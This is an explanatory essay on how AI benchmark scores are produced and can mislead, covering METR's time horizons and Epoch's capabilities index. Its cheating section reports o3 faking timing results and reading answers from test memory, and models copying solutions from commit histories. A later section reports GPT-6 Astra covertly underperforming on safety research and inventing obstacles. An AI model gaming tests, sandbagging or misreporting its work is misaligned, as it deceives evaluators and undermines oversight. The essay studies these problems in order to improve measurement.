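An easy way to check for contamination is to publish some questions, keep others private and compare the scores. Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that in October 2026, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Models that had memorised the public questions should have scored higher on them. The check works only if the two sets are equally hard.

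### Training towards the test

A model can get better at a test without having seen any of its questions. In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues' text-only model learned to answer chest X-ray questions without the X-rays.

Developers can raise a model's score by giving it a lot of practice on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. The industry calls training "benchmaxxing" when it raises scores in ways that users don't care about. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, describes models that have impressive release charts but fall short when people use them.

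Training a model on problems similar to those in a benchmark is harder to prove than contamination, because the model has no memorised answers that would reveal it. It is also hard to separate from real improvement, since a model trained on thousands of programming problems may become better at programming.

LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from programming competitions, so testers can use ones that appeared after a model's training ended. This rules out memorised answers, but a model trained on competition problems still has an advantage over one trained on other kinds of programming. A completely new kind of test is a better check of ability, at least until developers start training for it.

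### Which scores developers publish

Accurate scores can still mislead when developers choose which ones to publish. Suppose two models are equally able, and small differences and luck decide which scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. Each model will score higher on about ten, so each developer can publish an accurate chart in which its own model wins every time.

Baack and colleagues studied which benchmarks developers chose to highlight in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models from 11 developers. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common benchmark, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

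Developers also describe the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also features a new test that OpenAI built to measure whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The result may well be right, but readers cannot compare it with other companies' models until someone tests those too.

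The study by Baack and colleagues shows that company announcements are a poor source for a trend line, because the next announcement will probably feature different tests. It does not prove that developers hide bad results. The study covered only what companies highlighted in announcements, and other scores often appear in the longer technical documents. Developers also have good reasons to change benchmarks, since old ones saturate.

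The choice of tests can determine whether a new model looks like progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tests. Astra gained 19 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of complex work at a computer's command line. It lost 4 points on the programming test DeepSWE and about 45 rating points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work in 44 occupations. A developer could accurately report either improvement or decline by selecting among these results. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the tests before seeing any results and then publishing every result.

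### Scaffold, budget and attempts

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The adapted scaffold was also cheaper, at $19,000 for the whole test instead of $26,000.

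OpenAI had already noticed the effect with the previous model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's scaffold.

Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard scaffold treats all models alike, so its results are better for comparing them. The adapted scaffold's result is closer to what the model can do when someone sets it up well. Trying to get a model's best performance during a test is called elicitation, and a poorly elicited score can badly underestimate a model. Someone who compared Sol's score from the standard scaffold with Astra's from the adapted one would credit the model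 with 37 points that came from better software. ARC Prize made that mistake easy to avoid. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, along with results for every reasoning level it had tested.

Trends can also break when a tester improves its own software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Epoch also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks because it could not get the others to work properly on its systems. Its results may therefore differ slightly from a developer's for the same model.

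The amount of reasoning a model does can also change its score. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at its lowest effort setting and $3.26 at its highest. Companies also use the same setting names for different amounts of reasoning. At maximum effort, Astra generated about 27,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 generated 78,000, but their overall scores were the same.

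Extra reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly at the "xhigh" setting and 68% at "max". A model that hasn't learned a date can rarely work it out by reasoning for longer. But on FrontierMath, models were running out of tokens before Epoch raised the limit tenfold. Testers can report scores at several reasoning budgets so that readers can see whether the score is still rising at the highest one.

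The number of attempts has a simple effect. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four attempts 76% of the time. The programmer Simon Willison lists a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a test of analysing compiled programs. Its success rate per attempt could be as low as 70%, if all the tasks are equally hard, or as high as 99.2%, if the model either always or never solves each task.

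It is fair to count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds when someone can easily check which one worked, as an attacker breaking into a computer can. The single-attempt success rate is the relevant measure for a user who has to act on the first answer.

### Cheating during the test

Models sometimes score points without doing the task. In April 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried to game the scoring in about 1–2% of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. On one task that rewarded fast code, o3 replaced the timing functions so that slow code appeared to run quickly. On another, it read the correct values from the testing program's memory instead of calculating them.

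The same thing happened on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every past change to the code. The models found these solutions during the test rather than in their training data, so contamination does not explain the copying.

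A cheating rate of 1–2% barely matters when models score 50%, but it can decide the ranking when they all score 98%. The rate may also grow as models get better at navigating a computer. Testers can remove the histories, block the model's access to the scoring program and read the records of successful runs. They also have to decide whether to count a cheated task as a failure or exclude it from the score, and testers who decide differently will report different scores for the same runs.

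### When the model does not do its best

All of these measurements assume that the model is trying. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did not try. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions in safety research and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One researcher's project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

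OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the code in each pair was technically identical. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Scored against a hidden list of criteria, Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

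The six-point drop means Astra did nearly 40% less of the work. If all the items were equally hard, it would look like a loss of about half a unit of ability on the logistic curve, but Astra's ability had not changed, since the tasks were the same.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. It was still 5 points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra refused, and 4.7 after OpenAI also removed those in which Astra's reasoning showed a decision to hold back secretly. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning. This suggests that Astra works less hard when it has misgivings, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks that raise doubts may differ from the rest in other ways.

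In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams, who favours the explanation that the model finds safety research tasks "sketchy" but avoids refusing openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the performance gap by half, which fits this explanation. OpenAI found no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but could not rule out motives that never appear in its reasoning. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts, but OpenAI has not established exactly why.

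Underestimating a model's ability does the most harm in tests of dangerous abilities. Some of these tests, such as whether a model can evade a monitoring system, look very much like safety research, so a model with Astra's habit may score below its true ability on them. Testers cannot rely on the model's reasoning to reveal this, because the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of the sessions that first alarmed OpenAI's staff. Giving the model the same task under different descriptions, as OpenAI did, is a better check, but it will still miss a model that holds back equally under all of them.

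### What a wrong answer costs

Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model should always guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule that penalizes wrong guesses. The test originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models had no tools and were told to answer only if confident. Another AI model graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

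The score is:

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

A partially correct answer or an admission of ignorance scores zero. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) on average, so it should answer only if p is above 50%. The test also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get fully right.

The scoring rule changes which model ranks first. In the table, the shares of wrong answers, GPT-5's score and Gemini 4 Carbon's correct answers are calculated from the published figures.

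| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026) | 59% | 5% | 54 |

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks first. In 2025, GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, but Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest with the penalty. In autumn 2026, Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest with the penalty. Between those dates, GPT-5.5 ranked first on correct answers and third with the penalty, according to an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results. Scores from the two years are not comparable because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

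The one-point penalty for a wrong answer is a choice, and it affects the ranking. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon if the penalty is less than about half a point, and lower if it is more. Someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who looks up drug doses should want a penalty much larger than one point.

Under this rule, a model that never answered would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested in 2025. Even the share of correct answers depends partly on how often a model declines to answer. Carbon would probably have got more questions right if it had been instructed to guess.

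A change in caution can also look like a gain in knowledge. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while correct answers rose by only 4 points. Astra's much better score therefore comes mainly from guessing less. Knowing when not to answer is a useful ability, but a forecaster who wants to know how fast models are gaining knowledge should look at the 4-point rise in correct answers.

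### How much is luck

If a benchmark's tasks are a random sample of all those its authors could have chosen, the usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n tasks is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 81% has a margin of error of ±3.4 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. With 50 tasks, the margin is ±11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

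The formula is unreliable for scores close to 100%. The Wilson interval is better suited to extreme scores. GPT-6 Astra answered 40 of 41 questions correctly on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which gives a Wilson interval of about 87% to 99.6%.

When two models take the same test, the margin of error for the difference between their scores depends on how often one solves a task that the other fails. Suppose one solves 405 of 500 tasks and the other 390, a gap of 3 points. If the first model alone solved 30 tasks and the second alone solved 15, the margin is ±2.6 points and the gap is probably real. If those numbers were 60 and 45, the margin would be ±4.0 points and the gap could easily be chance. When an announcement gives only the two totals, readers can't tell which case applies.

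Repeating a test reduces only the effect of luck in the model's attempts. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found so little variation that they now run the full test once. But every run used the same questions, so the repetitions could not measure how much the choice of questions mattered. Artificial Analysis now uses 3,000 questions, which puts the margin of error for Fable 5.1's 68% at about ±1.7 points. Fable 5.1's nine-point lead over Carbon in correct answers is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

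On SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would have a margin of error of about ±5 points if the two models had attempted separate samples of 500 tasks. The margin is probably smaller because they attempted the same tasks. But all 500 come from 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well may solve many of its tasks, so the margin for Python programming in general is wider than this calculation gives. The calculation also leaves out the 82 faulty tasks, which could shift the score by up to 16 points.

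## Measuring ability by the length of tasks: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR estimates that the model has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose task length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. On the tasks METR used, the time human experts needed also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

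### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some, such as looking up a fact, take a person a few minutes, and the longest would take about 30 hours. Each task has a clear goal, and a program can mark the result.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) =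 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff test a model. They choose a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, then run the model six times on every task in the main set, up to a limit on time and tokens. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

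METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and σ is the logistic curve from the first section. METR estimates the other two numbers, h and α, for each model. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number α sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of a task's length counts as the same increase in difficulty. Some tasks are closely related, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

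Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and α is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than 240 minutes, so the model's chance of completing it is σ(1.2), or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 23%. The model's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, because σ(x) is 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below 240 minutes.

The same model therefore has a horizon of four hours or 48 minutes, depending on the success rate. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When METR first tested it in December 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Although the 50% horizon was a record, the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models.

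Someone who followed only the 80% chart would have seen no progress that month, but this may have been due to noise in the estimate of α. Nguyen and Fithian cite work for METR by Alexander Barry, who found that the curves predict results better when all models share one value of α. With a shared α, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so a model that sets a record on one also sets a record on the other.

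A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

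Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the model-task pairs they studied, the model's repeated runs all ended the same way. If the runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right probabilities, the figure would be about 60%. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks. METR mainly needs more tasks to measure horizons more precisely.

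### From 30 seconds to more than 12 hours

METR's original paper of March 2025 used 170 tasks and found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee lists some milestones on METR's chart as it stood in April 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
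| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The new suite shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024, although the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

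The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this only weakly confirms the original result. METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The two suites also share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

In the same update, METR switched to different testing software. On the old tasks, the switch alone lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. METR found a statistically significant difference in scores for two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3. It attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to chance.

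A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the suite's limit. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of roughly a year of progress at the doubling times METR measured for recent years.

As with a score of 40 out of 41, the model fails too few tasks to show where its ability ends, so a horizon of 10 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 50. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

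The result still surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In mid-January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, considered this prediction much too conservative, but advised readers not to take the 12-hour figure literally.

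METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". By 8 May, the time horizon had reached about 16 hours. That day, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a larger suite with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America gives the doubling time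 on the original chart as four months, which is close to the trend since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1 but shorter than the seven months found in the 2025 paper.

### The long tasks that nobody has timed

For 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR has no usable measurement of how long people take, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that if nobody has completed a task, the estimate comes from the task's creator or from an author who knows the task well.

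Measured human times are scarcest at the task lengths the newest models have reached. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. Adding long tasks narrowed the error bars. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates the error bars by resampling its tasks and runs, and treats every human time as exact, so they don't account for the possibility that a task rated at 16 hours would really take a person 8 hours or 30.

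In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to include these errors. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

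A uniform error in the human times does not change the doubling time, which depends only on ratios. If every human time is double its true value, every horizon is too, and the slope of the chart stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more harmful. Suppose METR's times are right for 4-minute tasks but double the true value for 16-hour tasks. Going from 4 minutes to 16 hours then appears to take 7.9 doublings, but the true number is 6.9, so the true doubling time is about 14% longer than the measured one.

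ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. Outsiders can't check this unless METR releases data on who attempted which tasks.

### What the critics object to

After METR published the Mythos result in May, alarmed posts spread on Twitter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried to calm readers in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised the design of METR's graph a year earlier. This time Marcus accepted the graph for the sake of argument, but objected that 50% success is a low bar because generative AI's main weakness is unreliability. He also thought it misleading to say that Mythos had "broken" the graph, since the same tasks leave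 plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success.

In reply to the general objection, METR says that a 99% horizon would be very hard to measure. In the worked example above, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has a 99% horizon of 71 seconds. METR would need a large number of tasks about that short, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If one task in 50 were impossible, no model could reach 99%. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

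METR's practical argument is sound, but its expectation about 99% success goes well beyond the data. A model could become much better at long tasks and still make occasional careless mistakes on short ones. Marcus is also right that measuring at 80% success leaves more room below 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements become unreliable. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is only three to four hours, so the 80% horizon is the safer number to follow for the newest models.

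Marcus adds that many recent gains probably come from the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. METR measures a model together with these tools, called its scaffold, so its chart doesn't show how much each contributes. This matters much more for predicting the effect of training larger models than for knowing what AI systems can do.

Another common objection is that the tasks are too clean. Lee points out that at work, goals change along the way, a task often depends on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. To measure this, METR checks each task for 16 kinds of "messiness". The average task has 3.2 of them, and no task has more than 8.

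METR largely agrees with the objection. It found in its original paper that models did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam goes further, arguing from internal company data that the 80% horizon on real research work is measured in minutes.

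METR has also tried the method in other fields. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In video understanding, however, the time a task takes people had little to do with whether a model succeeded. A time horizon means very little there, because the curve METR fits would be almost flat.

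Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, criticizes a graph that people often share as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. METR itself rejects inferring job losses from time horizons, so the dispute is partly about readers who skip its explanations. But the graph owes much of its appeal to its unit, because "twelve hours of work" sounds more like a statement about employment than "81% on SWE-bench Verified" does.

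The human testers are another weak point. Each task has only a few, and they are not representative of working programmers. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. Those who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Most importantly, the testers are new to each task. A programmer who already knows a project can fix a fault in it much faster than a contractor who has never seen the code.

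METR says a two-hour task means two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, and that its times are probably too long for an expert doing equivalent work in their everyday job. Naam cites an estimate that the difference can be as much as tenfold. If it were tenfold on every task, a 12-hour horizon would equal 72 minutes of work for that expert.

METR also introduces a bias in the opposite direction by averaging only the successful attempts. People who gave up or got the task wrong would presumably have needed longer, which is why ErnestScribbler's horizons rose when the analysis included them. The two biases may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. A claim that AI can do "a day's work" is therefore much less certain than a claim about how fast the horizon has grown.

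### Why a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was easier than it looks

Even if the human times were perfect, each doubling of task length might not add the same difficulty for an AI. METR's curve assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the length by ten. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for all 228 tasks and 26 models.

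They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. In their fuller version, an item response model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ, and related tasks can be hard or easy together.

The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of its length, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, the time a task takes people is a weak predictor of how hard it is for an AI. A model that can complete 2-minute tasks half the time therefore needs only a small improvement to complete 30-minute tasks half the time. Its time horizon then grows fifteenfold, which looks like nearly four ordinary doublings on METR's chart.

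To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. Their methods beat METR's straight line on all 12 measures of error. The advantage is clear only when the results for many models are combined, and for most individual models it could be due to chance.

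The change matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of which date from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis gives no reason to lower the figures for 2026. It is also consistent with exponential growth in the horizon since 2019. But the trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, at about four minutes, so part of the increase since then was in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder.

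The item response model also gives each AI model an ability score unrelated to minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores, the scores matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of overall ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. A straight line through all the tasks averages out the flat stretch, because each model's position depends on its results at every task length.

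This analysis assumes that the tasks are representative and the human times accurate, so it cannot resolve Marcus's objections or the doubts about the testers. It does give forecasters a reason for caution, because the suite's tasks end at about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If there is another flat stretch between a day and a month, a modest improvement in models could sharply raise the time horizon, while a steep stretch could stall it even as models continue to improve.

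### How the threshold decides the date

Forecasters who rely on time horizons have to extrapolate far beyond 30 hours. They choose a required horizon and count the doublings left to reach it, as the AI Futures Project does in its simple calculation.

Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as four hours. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 5.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which was the pace since 2024 in METR's original suite, it would reach a work-month in about 19 months. The table shows how this estimate changes with the threshold and the doubling time. The other two doubling times, 2.9 months since 2024 and 4.3 months since 2023, come from Time Horizon 1.1.

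| Required horizon | Doublings from 4 hours | At 2.9 months each | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.4 | 16 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.6 | 31 months | 38 months | 45 months |
| 125 work-years (250,000 hours) | 15.9 | 46 months | 57 months | 69 months |

Counting from May 2026, the three dates in the middle column are the end of 2027, the summer of 2029 and early 2031. A forecaster who thinks a month-long horizon is enough to automate programming and one who thinks it takes a 125-year horizon can accept every measurement METR has made and still disagree by more than three years about when it will happen.

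Errors in the starting point matter much less. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same Mythos model's horizon at 3.1 hours, and starting there delays every date by a little over a month. Even if all of METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's test, the dates would move by only about four months. Better measurements of today's models would therefore do little to settle the disagreement over the threshold.

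The threshold matters less if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon reaches a work-month in about 16 months, three work-years in 24 and 125 work-years in 29. The gap between reaching the lowest and highest thresholds falls from 38 months to about 14. Under that assumption, the horizon would pass any length within three years.

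METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity by a fixed date. That comparison covered models released up to March 2025, so it is little help in judging whether the growth rate has since begun to rise. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of a curve that later levels off can look just like an exponential.

The higher thresholds would be very hard to test directly. METR counts work as one long task only if people cannot easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. But projects of 125 work-years are usually done by teams that divide up the work. Timing one person on a task of three work-years would take METR three years, about as long as the trend in the middle column takes to reach that threshold.

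## Combining many benchmarks into one index, and what a point on it means

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from the scores models have already received on 41 benchmarks, and gives each model a single number, such as 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. The index needs no human times, whereas METR had to pay people to attempt its tasks before it could place models on a scale of minutes. Ho and colleagues explain the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded that work and some of its researchers took part, but the index belongs to Epoch.

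Combining benchmarks is difficult because most models have scores on only a few of them. The paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. The oldest and newest models often have no benchmark in common, because strong models get nearly everything right on old tests and weak models get nearly everything wrong on new ones.

### How the index links models that never took the same test

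The index uses the logistic curve from the first section, applied to a model's average score on a whole benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. It is low if the benchmark's tasks range from very easy to very hard, and high if they are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

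Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model P scores 27% on it and model Q scores 88%. Reading the curve backwards from these scores gives P an ability of −1 and Q an ability of 2, so they are three units apart.

On a harder benchmark, Q scores 12% and a newer model, R, scores 50%. If the slope is again 1, Q's score puts it two units below the benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 4. R's ability is also 4, since a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. R is then five units ahead of P, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts that P would score less than 1% on the harder benchmark and that R would score 98% on the easier one.

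This result depends on the harder benchmark's slope. If the slope is 2, a score of 12% puts Q only one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty and R's ability are both 3 instead of 4. Scores from another model that took both tests can show which slope is right. Suppose model S scored 95% on the easier benchmark, which gives it an ability of about 3. It should score 27% on the harder one if the slope is 1, and 50% if the slope is 2.

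No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes fits the real scores exactly, so a computer adjusts all of them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

The links are weakest for new benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

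### The scores behind the index and how Epoch fixes its scale

Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, with a consistent setup. The other scores come from leaderboards, benchmark creators and model developers, and often involve different scaffolds. When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different setups, Ho and colleagues take the highest.

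Developers may publish only flattering scores or train their models towards popular tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which leading developers had reported scores with ten for which they had not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two and a half months of progress at the average pace. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so chance could explain the difference. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

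The scores do not determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α × (C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

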